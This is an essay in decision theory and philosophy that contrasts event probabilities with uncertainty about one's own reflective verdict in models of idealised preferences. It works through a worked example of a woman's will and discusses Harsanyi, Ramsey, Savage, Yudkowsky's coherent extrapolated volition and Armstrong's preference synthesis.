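# Two readings of probability in models of idealised preferences: future events or the outcome of one's own reflection

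## Idealised preferences and the places where probability enters

A person's idealised preferences are the preferences she would have under better conditions, usually with more information and after careful reflection. Some writers call them extrapolated values. Philosophers have used the idea to define what is good for a person, welfare economists to correct for irrational choices, and writers on artificial intelligence to describe what a very powerful AI should aim at. Models of idealised preferences usually contain probabilities, and the same number in the same formula can be either the probability of some future event or the probability that the person would favour one side after reflection.

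### Why replace the preferences people have

On the simplest theory of this family, a thing is good for someone if and only if she desires it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a counterexample in which a person may want to take a very strong drug because she does not know its long-term effects. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, cites an experiment that raises another problem. Workers chose between a chocolate bar and an apple, to arrive at noon a week later, and their choice depended on whether they were asked early or late in the afternoon. The time of asking should make no difference to what is good for them next week. Beck also discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's case of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it immediately afterwards. If she picks cake over fruit during a binge,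 it seems odd to treat the cake as what she really prefers.

The economist John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, kept preferences as the standard for judging people's lives rather than adopting an outside one such as pleasure. Under his principle of preference autonomy, the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. But he also thought it absurd that anyone should owe the same help to utterly unreasonable wants as to reasonable ones. To keep both claims, he distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those shown in behaviour, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a frame of mind suited to rational choice. Officially, this correction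 appeals only to the person's own preferences.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described the correction as a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant available information, as vividly as possible, and the desire counts as rational if it survives.

Later accounts required more than the available information, and Shemmer sets out how the requirements grew. Knowing the facts about the desired object does not seem enough, since the person must also know the alternatives. She must also understand them, and perhaps she must have lived each of the lives open to her before she can compare them. By this point the informed self is very different from the actual person. An unschooled labourer's informed counterpart may know mathematics and long to prove a hard theorem, but that desire has little to do with what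 would make the labourer's life go well.

Peter Railton dealt with this by turning the informed self into an adviser. In *Moral Realism* (1986), an actual person A becomes A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no errors in choosing means to his ends. A+ then reports what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual position. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents this extra step as a guard against the conditional fallacy, which arises when the imagined improvement itself changes the thing being defined. Railton's example, which Zhuang (2025) retells in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, is a man called Lonnie who feels unwell and wants milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, and they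 are what is good for him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his request but would not help him get the diamond.

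Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out such a volition for humankind, which he describes as what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing about some specific thing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives an example of partial agreement. On reflection, nearly everyone might still object to an AI that turned people into paperclips, while their tastes in pizza toppings continued to differ. The AI should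 then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. The restatement also advises against using the scheme as the goal for anyone's first advanced AI, arguing that it is far too hard to get right at the first attempt.

These accounts leave much unspecified about how a person gets from her present preferences to her idealised ones. A reflection procedure specifies the steps (which information, how much time, which arguments in which order), and its verdict is the preferences or decision it ends in. Some economists doubt that any such process exists. Beck reports that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that "purifying" preferences assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that no plausible psychology supports this picture. Beck replies that purified preferences can be those a person would have if her attitudes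 met certain standards of coherence, whether or not any mental process would produce them.

That reply may well save the concept, but it does not tell an observer what a given person would prefer. Zhuang gives the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and turns on the radio, but hears only boring news. He does not know that there is a music festival near his flat. Someone who knew that David loves music might say with some confidence that a fully informed David would want him to go, but people can love concerts for the atmosphere, and some discover music late. Zhuang uses the case as part of an argument against Railton's account. Even a defender of Railton would have to admit that, in practice, claims about idealised preferences are often estimates, which are naturally expressed as probabilities.

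### Credence, chance and expected utility

Suppose Fred is 70 per cent sure that the diamond is in box A, when it is actually in box B. His 0.7 is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It describes Fred's belief, not the diamond's location. A chance is an objective probability, which belongs to a process in the world. A radioactive atom with a one-in-two chance of decaying within the hour has that chance whatever anyone believes about it. Harsanyi's theory covers both credences and chances. He speaks of risk where all the probabilities are known and objective, and of uncertainty where some are unknown or may not even exist as objective probabilities, so that the decision maker has to use subjective ones.

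A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a surgical operation that usually succeeds. To compare lotteries, one needs a measure of how much the outcomes matter to the person, called utility. In the version that Harsanyi takes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, we infer someone's utilities from the risks he will accept. Harsanyi's Mr X pays $5 for a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. On average the ticket returns one dollar, so in money terms it is a bad bargain. But he may need the $1,000 for the deposit on a car and hardly notice the loss of $5. If losing $5 lowers his utility by one unit, the prize must be worth at least 1,000 units to him, because a thousandth of 1,000 is one.

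The sum behind that example is expected utility: the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability, with the results added together. For outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

Harsanyi (1978) holds in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* that a rational decision maker values any lottery at its expected utility. He regarded the postulates behind this rule as inescapable for policy decisions. Real people often violate them, and Beck names the Allais paradox as probably the best-known example. A defender of idealised preferences can count these violations among the errors that reflection would correct, though this assumes that reflection would lead people to the rule.

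Probability therefore enters these models at several points, and idealisation affects it differently at each. It enters the utilities, because gambles are used to measure them. It also enters wherever a person does not know what an option will lead to. Here better information can remove a credence, as Fred would no longer have his credence of 0.7 if he saw inside the boxes. A true chance, like that of the atom, would remain however much a person knew about the present.

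A further probability concerns what the person would end up wanting. Yudkowsky imagines distant future selves who have an 80 per cent probability of attaching a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. He calls this kind of unpredictability the spread of a volition. The 80 per cent is the probability that they would value cheesecake, not that there will be any. LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition gives a more philosophical version, in which what is right for a person at a given moment is whatever the extrapolation of her mind would yield. Logic fixes that result, but people are still uncertain about it because nobody can carry out the extrapolation.

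### Ana's will

Ana has to decide who will inherit her money. She can leave it all to her family (F), leave it all to a hospital (H), or split it between them (S). She has not made up her mind, but she thinks that reflection would end in one of two ways. Either she would conclude that kin come first (K), or that need comes first (N). These are her candidate verdicts, the verdicts that reflection might reach as far as she can now tell. She gives K a credence of 0.6 and N a credence of 0.4. The values of the three options depend on which verdict is hers:

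| Candidate verdict | Ana's credence | Family (F) | Hospital (H) | Split (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin first (K) | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Need first (N) | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

If these values are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the 7 means that under K, Ana would be indifferent between the split for certain and a lottery with a probability of 0.7 for F and 0.3 for H, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Under N, the same holds with F and H swapped. On either verdict, she would rank the split second but well above the midpoint of the scale. The example assumes the common scale from 0 to 10, because neither row by itself fixes how a unit under K compares with a unit under N.

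The example also assumes that each verdict would give Ana a complete ranking, which she now lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes how an incomplete set of preferences may have an underlying complete set, which the person can reach through introspection, observation or inference. Ana hopes this is true of her own preferences.

Now suppose that someone sums up Ana's situation in the formula 0.6F + 0.4H. There are two ways to take it.

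On the prospective reading, the probabilities in the model are chances or credences of future events. The 0.6 could be a chance. Ana's lawyer might draft a will under which an official draws a ball from an urn with six red balls and four white ones. If the ball is red, the family inherits everything, and if it is white, the hospital does. The family's chance of inheriting would be 0.6 even if Ana had finished reflecting years ago. The 0.6 could also be a credence. Ana might leave everything to the family if her son is living in the country when she dies, and otherwise to the hospital, and be 60 per cent confident that he will be.

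The formula might instead describe the state of Ana's thinking, with no urn or condition about her son. Ana has a credence of 0.6 that after reflection she would put kin first and so settle on F, which has the highest value in that row. This is the deliberative reading, in which the probabilities express uncertainty about what the person would decide after reflecting. On this reading, 0.6F + 0.4H is not a fourth option beside F, H and S, and a lawyer could not write it into a will. Whether Ana should still value her options as if she faced a gamble between F and H is a separate, contested question.

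Both names are merely descriptive, and neither belongs to an established terminology.

The two readings differ in what the probability is about, as we can see by asking what would turn the 0.6 into a 1 or a 0. Ana's uncertainty about the urn ends when somebody draws a ball, however hard she thinks beforehand, while her uncertainty about the verdict ends only when she finishes thinking. The distinction is less sharp where reflection includes gathering facts. If Ana learned that her family was deep in debt, her credence in K might rise, so her uncertainty about the verdict may include some ordinary uncertainty about the world. In Fred's case, a single fact accounts for the whole gap between what he asks for and what he would want. Still, Ana's credence about the debts and her credence about her verdict concern different propositions, and the second can stay at 0.6 even when she knows everything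 about the debts.

They also differ in the standpoint from which someone holds the probability. Ana and her lawyer are both forecasting when they consider the urn, and with the same information they have no obvious reason to arrive at different numbers. They can also forecast the verdict. A lawyer who has known Ana for thirty years might put 0.6 on K from what he remembers of her, and Ana could try to do the same by rereading her old letters. But Ana also has to make up her mind. When she asks whether family should come before strangers in greater need, she is weighing the claims of the two, and her old letters do not settle that. Her credence in K may then fall because an argument for the hospital has persuaded her, whereas the lawyer would lower his only on learning that the argument had persuaded her or probably would.

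## The prospective reading: probabilities of future events

Suppose that Ana has finished reflecting and has come down on the side of kin. Leaving everything to her family is now worth 10 to her, the split 7 and the hospital 0. She may still be uncertain where her money will go, because a will that depends on where her son is living could send it either way. On the prospective reading, the model's probabilities express only this kind of uncertainty. Reflection fixes the utilities, and the probabilities belong to events outside it. (Reflection may itself involve chance, which raises problems of its own.) The value of an option a is

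V(a) = P(e₁)u(a, e₁) + … + P(eₙ)u(a, eₙ),

where exactly one of the events e₁ to eₙ will happen, P(e) is the probability of e, and u(a, e) is the utility, by the person's idealised preferences, of what a leads to if e happens. P can be a chance or a credence, and the two versions need different information about the person.

### Lotteries with given chances

In the objective version, which comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, the probabilities are inputs. We tell the person the chances, ask her to rank lotteries, and infer only her utilities from the ranking.

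A ranking of the outcomes alone would not be enough, because averaging the numbers assigned to them makes sense only if the distances between those numbers mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes are numbered 2 and 4 in the first gamble, and 0 and 5 in the second. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, we could replace the 5 with 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average.

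Lotteries give meaning to the distances between utilities. The same entry gives the example of someone who would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and that of Amsterdam at 0, then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with a chance p of Cardiff and 1 − p of Amsterdam. She may well take the lottery if p is 0.95, and may keep Bangkok if p is 0.4. Suppose we adjust p and find that she is indifferent at p = 0.75. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so the utility of Bangkok is also 0.75. If she had been willing to give up Bangkok for a very small chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been close to Amsterdam's.

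The two end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up. The numbers therefore have no absolute meaning, and they cannot be compared between people. Two travellers could give identical answers even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

The calculation assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions on her ranking:

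- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Without this, our search for p might never end.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she also ranks a lottery that yields B with probability p, and otherwise C, at least as high as one that yields A with probability p, and otherwise C.

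Their theorem is that a person's ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if it orders them by expected utility for some utility function.

### Credences recovered from choices

Nobody can tell Ana the chance that her son will be living in the country when she dies. In the subjective version, we therefore infer both her credences and her utilities from her choices. Frank Ramsey sketched how to do this in 1926. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* quotes his argument that if we are to fit our beliefs to the probabilities, we must be able to measure the beliefs as well as the probabilities.

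Ramsey started from what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity does not matter to the person in itself. Whether a certain coin lands heads would usually qualify. Take two outcomes with different utilities x and y, and let b be her credence in heads. Suppose she is indifferent between getting x on heads and y on tails, and getting y on heads and x on tails. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows,

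bx + (1 − b)y = by + (1 − b)x.

This simplifies to (2b − 1)(x − y) = 0, and since x and y differ, b must be 0.5. We now have an event that she believes to degree one half, without having asked her for a number. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey used such propositions to measure the strength of a person's preferences, and then derived the person's other credences from those strengths. Suppose Ana is indifferent between the will that depends on her son and a less attractive split worth 6 to her. Then 10b + 0(1 − b) = 6, where b is now her credence that he will be in the country, so b is 0.6.

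But that last step works only if the family's inheritance is worth 10 to her wherever her son lives. She may care about it more if he is nearby and can look after the house, in which case the 0.6 reflects both her belief and how much she cares about the inheritance. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete and notes that Ramsey's whole system relies on ethically neutral propositions.

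Leonard Savage published the best-known version in 1954. He distinguished outcomes, which a person cares about, from states of the world, which she is uncertain about and cannot control. He defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, retells his example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. If the egg is good, she gets a six-egg omelette, and if it is rotten, she has to throw the omelette away. Savage derived a person's credences from her preferences. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, for example, presumably thinks heads more likely. He proved that if a person's ranking of acts meets six axioms, it determines exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and its unit.

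Savage's method requires far more than a ranking of a few holidays. It requires a ranking of all possible acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, and some of these acts make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Similarly, if one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, some act must lead to that outcome when the weather is cold. Real people have no opinion about such acts. An idealised person might, although it is odd to expect careful reflection to produce a ranking that includes impossible acts.

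### The case for events

A bet on a future event can be settled once the event has happened. After someone has drawn the ball from Ana's urn, or after she has died and her executor has found out where her son lives, everybody can see which outcome is due. A bet on what she would conclude after ideal reflection is much harder to settle, because in most cases nobody will ever carry out the reflection. The procedures above depend on offers that the person can take seriously, and Ana can take a bet on an urn seriously.

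The axioms were also designed for events. Independence is plausible because a lottery yields at most one of its prizes. If the ball is red, Ana never receives what she would have received on white, so it is hard to see why that should affect how she ranks the prizes on red. It is a separate question whether the axioms are equally plausible when verdicts replace events.

Finally, the method measures how much a person prefers one thing to another, which models of idealised preferences often need. If we know only that Ana puts the family first, the split second and the hospital last, we cannot tell whether she would regard the split as a generous compromise or a near-disaster. We can tell from her 7, even if she never faces a real lottery. Yudkowsky's scheme, in which a minority's strong preference can outweigh a majority's weak one, needs this kind of measure. It also needs a way to compare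 the strength of different people's preferences, which the lotteries do not provide.

### Whose probabilities?

Event probabilities fit awkwardly with full information. Railton's A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of his surroundings. If an equally well-informed Ana+ knew where the son would be living at Ana's death, her credence would be 1 or 0, and the conditional will would be worth either 10 or 0 to her. A probability of 0.6 in the model could not then be her credence, and we would have to ask whose it is.

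The answer can change the recommendation. Suppose that for tax reasons Ana cannot leave everything to the family and has to choose between the split, worth 7, and the will that depends on her son, and that each outcome is worth the same to her wherever he lives. By her own credence of 0.6, the conditional will is worth 6, so she should choose the split. Her lawyer has heard that the son is buying a house nearby and puts the probability at 0.9. With his credence and the same utilities, the conditional will is worth 9, so she should choose that.

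None of the available sources of these probabilities is ideal. If we use the present person's credences, Fred, who is 70 per cent sure that the diamond is in box A, should choose box A, which is the mistake idealisation was supposed to correct. We could use an adviser's credences instead, but if the adviser knows everything, these will again all be 1 or 0. An adviser who knows only what the evidence now supports will have credences in between, but then we must specify which evidence counts. Using chances would avoid having to choose a person, since chances do not depend on what anyone believes. But there may be no such thing as the chance that Ana's son will emigrate, and even the chance of drawing a particular colour from the urn is doubtful if the position of the balls and the movement of the hand already fix the colour.

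The best reply separates measuring utilities from using them. Ana+ need not be ignorant of anything for us to measure her utilities. We describe an imaginary lottery with stated chances and ask how she would rank it, much as a chess player can assess a position that never arises in the game. *VNM expected utility theory*, a LessWrong post, notes that the von Neumann-Morgenstern proof assumes the agent knows the probabilities as they are given to her. Ana+ can accept the stated chances for the sake of the question.

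That deals with measurement, but the model still needs a source of probabilities for choice. The most sensible source is probably the best evidence available to whoever has to choose, since that person can act on it. The resulting preferences are idealised in their values but only partly in their beliefs, and Fred may still get the wrong box.

### Risk

Another objection is that the utilities may reflect Ana's attitude to risk as well as how good she thinks each outcome is. She is indifferent between the split and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of everything going to the family, so the method gives the split a utility of 0.7, whatever the reason for her indifference. She may think the split is 70 per cent of the way up from the hospital to the family. Or she may think it only half as good as leaving everything to the family, but want better odds because she hates gambling with an inheritance.

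Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, collect several versions of this complaint. They cite Lara Buchak's view that two rational people could agree on the value of every outcome and on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether to take a bet, because they accept different levels of risk. They also retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to exchange it for an even chance of no copies or three. A decision analyst concludes that he must be averse to risk. The gambler says this is nonsense, because he has trained himself out of risk aversion, and that he refused because a second and third copy would be of almost no use to him. Someone else might refuse the same offer because he dislikes risk, and the method would treat the two men alike.

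In the Allais paradox, no utility function fits the choices at all. Bradley and Stefánsson use a draw of one ticket from a hundred:

| Ticket drawn | L1 pays | L2 pays | L3 pays | L4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | $1 million | nothing | $1 million |
| 2 to 11 | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a certain million, and also L3 to L4, because they are likely to get nothing either way and may as well try for the five million. But L1 and L2 differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets they are identical to L3 and L4. Preferring L2 to L1 requires that

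0.01[u($1m) − u($0)] > 0.1[u($5m) − u($1m)],

and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. Both preferences together violate independence, although many people find them perfectly reasonable even after somebody has explained the problem.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject decision theorists' two standard replies to the general complaint. The first is that people can say how much they value an outcome only by considering gambles on it. But Hansson's gambler does not need a precise figure for the value of a third copy to know why he refused. The second is that utility merely summarises a pattern of preferences and was never supposed to describe anything in the mind. Buchak calls this view formalism, and contrasts it with the view that utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire.

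Formalism is consistent, but it fits idealised preferences poorly. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, anyone who uses utilities to recommend a choice has to assume that those utilities exist before the choice and independently of it. An adviser to Ana has to assume this too. If her 7 partly reflects a dislike of urns, it overstates how good the split is when no urn is involved. The order of family, split and hospital stays the same, but the distances between them are wrong, and measuring those distances was the reason for using lotteries.

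One way to repair the method is to include the gamble in the description of the outcomes. *VNM expected utility theory* discusses a parent who would be equally happy for her son or her daughter to get a free car but would rather toss a coin, because that is fair. We could count "the daughter gets the car by a fair toss" as a slightly better outcome than "the daughter gets the car". According to the post, however, this undermines the theorem, which assumes that the source of the randomness does not matter to the person. Buchak's own theory adds a function for attitudes to risk, separate from utility and probability. Bradley and Stefánsson think that this separates risk too sharply from the rest of what people want. They treat attitudes to risk as desires about how chances are distributed, and use an extension of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to measure utility without assuming that a lottery's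 value is proportional to its chances.

On any of these repairs, the probabilities still concern events, so the objection counts against the simple measuring procedure more than against the prospective reading. If Ana still disliked gambling with the inheritance after careful reflection, that dislike would belong to her idealised preferences, and the model should represent it as a dislike of gambling.

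### People who have not made up their minds

The example so far assumes that Ana has reached her verdict. Before she does, the procedure fails at its first step. Suppose we ask her whether she would exchange the split for the lottery with a 0.7 chance of the family getting everything and a 0.3 chance of the hospital getting everything. If kin come first, the two options are equally good. If need comes first, the lottery is worth only 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, and she should keep the split. She does not know which comes first, so she has no point of indifference to report.

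We could make Ana choose anyway. If preferring something just means choosing it, her preferences would then be complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, because she has to choose something. But Beck's workers chose differently between chocolate and apples depending on the time of the afternoon, and a forced choice today might show as little about what Ana would want on reflection. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preferences as judgements, and many of them think rationality does not require a judgement on every pair of options. One example in the encyclopedia is whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. According to the entry, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could complete her ranking without breaking the other rules. Ana meets this requirement because she could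 complete hers by putting either kin or need first, but it gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, offers a way to attribute preferences to people like Ana. She argues against Bradley's view that preferences are judgements, which implies that someone who has not made up her mind has a gap in her preferences. Thoma proposes instead that a person prefers whatever is more desirable in the light of all her relevant attitudes, even if she has not judged it so, provided that ideal deliberation could lead her to that judgement. Ana might then already prefer the family to the hospital without knowing it. This helps if her attitudes do favour one side, but we would still be unsure which, and that uncertainty is not about a future event.

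*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the deeper worry that utility representations neglect the possibility that a person's values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. If the claims of kin and of need are incommensurable, reflection may never give Ana the numbers in either row of her table.

A defender of the prospective reading can fairly reply that the model is meant to describe Ana only after reflection, when her values have settled. But this is a limitation, because the model can represent either row of her table but not her current uncertainty about which row is hers.

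### Armstrong's synthesised utility function

Stuart Armstrong tried to avoid this problem by constructing a utility function from preferences that are still unsettled. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want. The AI makes most of the inferences, but people have to supply the right assumptions and the method for combining the preferences it infers.

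In *a theory of human values*, Armstrong starts with the judgements in a person's own mental models, such as that one outcome is better than another or that some action was a mistake. He counts only judgements from reasonable situations, real or hypothetical. For example, he counts the fact that Mr Y would have wanted sushi if he had walked past the restaurant, but not what Mr Y would want after brain surgery, because people can come to endorse almost anything under the right conditions. For the same reason, Armstrong gives no direct weight to what people would want in Yudkowsky's extrapolated conditions, which he considers highly untypical, but he does count a person's present wish to follow such preferences.

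The preferences that remain often conflict, as when someone wants to be both generous and rich. Armstrong turns each into a utility function, weights it by how intensely the person holds it, and adds the results. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he instead suggests a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest value, so satisfying one preference cannot easily make up for frustrating another. Preferences about preferences can change the weights and, if strong enough, the method itself.

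His weights resemble the probabilities in Ana's formula, but they measure strength of feeling. A weight of 0.6 on kin would mean that she feels strongly about her family, not that some event has a 0.6 chance of happening or that she has a credence of 0.6 that reflection would favour kin.

Armstrong admits that some of his choices are arbitrary. He compares them to giving an AI a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor and letting it finish the design. He wants a utility function because it is stable, since events tend to push an agent that does not maximise expected utility into becoming one that does. He would rather start from an adequate function than rely on random drift. Stability is a good reason to give an AI some utility function, but a weaker reason to think that this particular one contains what the person would want on reflection.

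One reader of the post worried that if there is a true moral theory, Armstrong's scheme might allocate only a small fraction of the universe's resources according to it, and added that many people have terrible preferences about their own preferences. Armstrong replied that he was aiming for an adequate result, not an optimal one, which he doubts exists. Another reader, who knew the economics literature, asked how the project related to it. The reply in the thread was that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory comes closest but assumes a coherent agent, which people are not, partly because they don't know what their values are or should be.

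*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* makes the more technical criticism that the proposal has too many hand-designed parts, and suggests that much of the difficulty may be hidden in the step of extracting preferences. It also questions letting people's views on how to reason shape the result, since people often say things about reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. Armstrong later worked through a simple artificial agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and suspected afterwards that there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

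An exchange under the original post considered whether the AI would have to learn to do philosophy if someone, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, wanted to work out his values that way. Armstrong answered that one could run a simulated MacAskill until he thought he had found a good way of doing philosophy. But Armstrong expected his own system to produce something less satisfying, whose construction MacAskill could more or less understand but which would not fit together as he would like. The simulation would be a reflection procedure ending in MacAskill's own verdict, whereas the synthesis would give him a utility function without waiting for that verdict.

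## The deliberative reading: uncertainty about what one would decide

The deliberative reading brings Ana's doubt about which row of her table is hers into the model. Each candidate verdict v has a credence c(v) and a utility function uᵥ, which assigns every option the value it has for her if v turns out to be her verdict. We can then calculate how likely she is to rank one option above another after reflection:

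π(a, b) = the sum of c(v) over all verdicts v for which uᵥ(a) > uᵥ(b).

For Ana, π(F, H) = 0.6, because she would rank the family above the hospital only if she concluded that kin come first. That conclusion would also lead her to rank the family above the split and the split above the hospital, so π(F, S) and π(S, H) are also 0.6.

### A forecast or an open question

The 0.6 could be a forecast, like one Ana's lawyer might make from what he remembers of her. It could also measure how strongly the reasons Ana has weighed so far favour kin. Any value other than 1 or 0 would then mean that she hasn't settled the question.

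Suppose Ana's sister, who has watched her make every big decision of her life, tells her that Ana always sides with the family in the end. If the 0.6 is a forecast, it should rise, perhaps to 0.9. But the sister has given no argument for putting family first, and the hospital's patients need the money as much as before, so the question is still as open for Ana as it was.

The two numbers also differ when Ana expects to decide badly. She may think that need probably comes first, yet know that a weekend with her son will make her feel so guilty that she leaves him everything. A forecast of what she will do next month should favour the family, although she thinks the reasons favour the hospital. Idealisation is supposed to exclude this kind of pressure, so the relevant forecast is of the verdict she would reach by a specified reflection procedure. If the procedure does not exclude the guilt,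 an accurate forecast will include its effect.

### Deciding and predicting

G. E. M. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), distinguished expressions of intention from estimates of the future by the kind of justification people give. Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, explains the difference with a match. You may predict that you will lose because your opponent is better, or you may decide to lose on purpose. Either way you expect to lose. When you predict, you use evidence to answer whether you will lose, a question you could ask about anybody. When you decide, you answer whether to lose, based on whatever you think counts in favour of losing. Hieronymi adds, crediting Richard Moran, that another person's word also bears on the predictive question, though it is not quite evidence.

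Predicting that you will do something, however confidently, is not the same as deciding to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. To walk intentionally, though, you still have to decide to, and you will decide for reasons that favour walking, not because of evidence that you will walk.

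This is why some philosophers think that a verdict has authority only if the person reaches it by answering the practical question. Stuart Hampshire (1967) argued in *Freedom of Mind* that whatever we discover about the causes of a man's beliefs, it remains up to him to decide, in the light of argument, what he believes and what he aims at. Hampshire and Hart (1958) argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* that a man who claims to predict his own actions with certainty from past experience implies that they are to some degree involuntary. On this view, even a perfectly reliable forecast of K would not give Ana a reason to put kin first. The neuroscientists could use their chip to make such a forecast come true without strengthening her family's claim on the money.

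Hieronymi accepts the distinction but not the conclusion that people must put their predictions aside when they decide. Suppose a close friend is sure that you will adopt a certain child. You trust her and admit that you know you will, but you have not decided, because you do not yet see the reasons as she expects you to see them. As you come to see them, you will probably become more confident that she was right. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that carries a 30 per cent risk of a terminal illness, whatever you do. The illness is uncertain but does not depend on your decisions, whereas the adoption is certain and does. On this view, Ana can hold a forecast of 0.6 or even 0.99 while she makes up her mind, provided she does not let it stand in for the reasons. (Other philosophers deny that she can have any credence about a choice she is still deliberating about.)

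Forecasts of one's own conduct also have a legitimate use, which Stephen White defends in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*. In his example, it would be nice to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will say something cruel once she is on the phone. White thinks you arguably should not ring, and suggests an email instead. Berislav Marušić objects that if you consult evidence about something that is up to you, you treat it as if it were not up to you. White replies that you are only admitting that you cannot settle now how you will speak later, though you will still be responsible for what you say.

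White also limits when people may act on predictions of their own weakness. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, reasons that he will betray his friend's confidence sooner or later, so he may as well do it today and enjoy some popularity. White rules this out because Pierre would profit from his weakness, gaining a benefit he would have to forgo if he were more loyal. By the same standard, Ana may sign her will before the weekend with her son, but she may not promise him everything today by reasoning that she will give in anyway.

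White's defence covers predictions about later choices, but he agrees that a prediction of how you will settle the question in front of you is no reason to settle it one way or the other. So Ana can use a forecast of her verdict to plan around her reflection, for instance by leaving enough time for it, but not to reach the verdict. Other people cannot answer the practical question for her, so if she fell into a coma, a forecast might be the best guide her lawyer had.

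### Peterson's theory of indecision

In *Om velighet* ("On Indecision"), Martin Peterson uses a forecast to measure how undecided a person is. The essay restates in Swedish a theory he published in English in 2006. In his example, you are choosing between Fanta and Coca-Cola. You have drunk both many times and know exactly how they taste, but you do not know which you want now. Learning more about the drinks, even about their molecules, might not help.

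The psychologist Duncan Luce explained such cases as a failure of discrimination, in which the undecided person has a true preference but cannot detect it. The economist Robert Sugden similarly speaks of taste states, one in which you prefer Fanta and another in which you prefer Coca-Cola. Peterson asks what independent reason we have to believe in such states, since nobody can observe them. If you eventually make up your mind, you may have discovered your true preference or simply acquired a new one. Indecision also comes in degrees, but being in the Fanta state does not. Peterson does not think it unreasonable to add credences about one's taste states, but he finds it complicated. The model of Ana has much the same structure, with verdicts in place of taste states.

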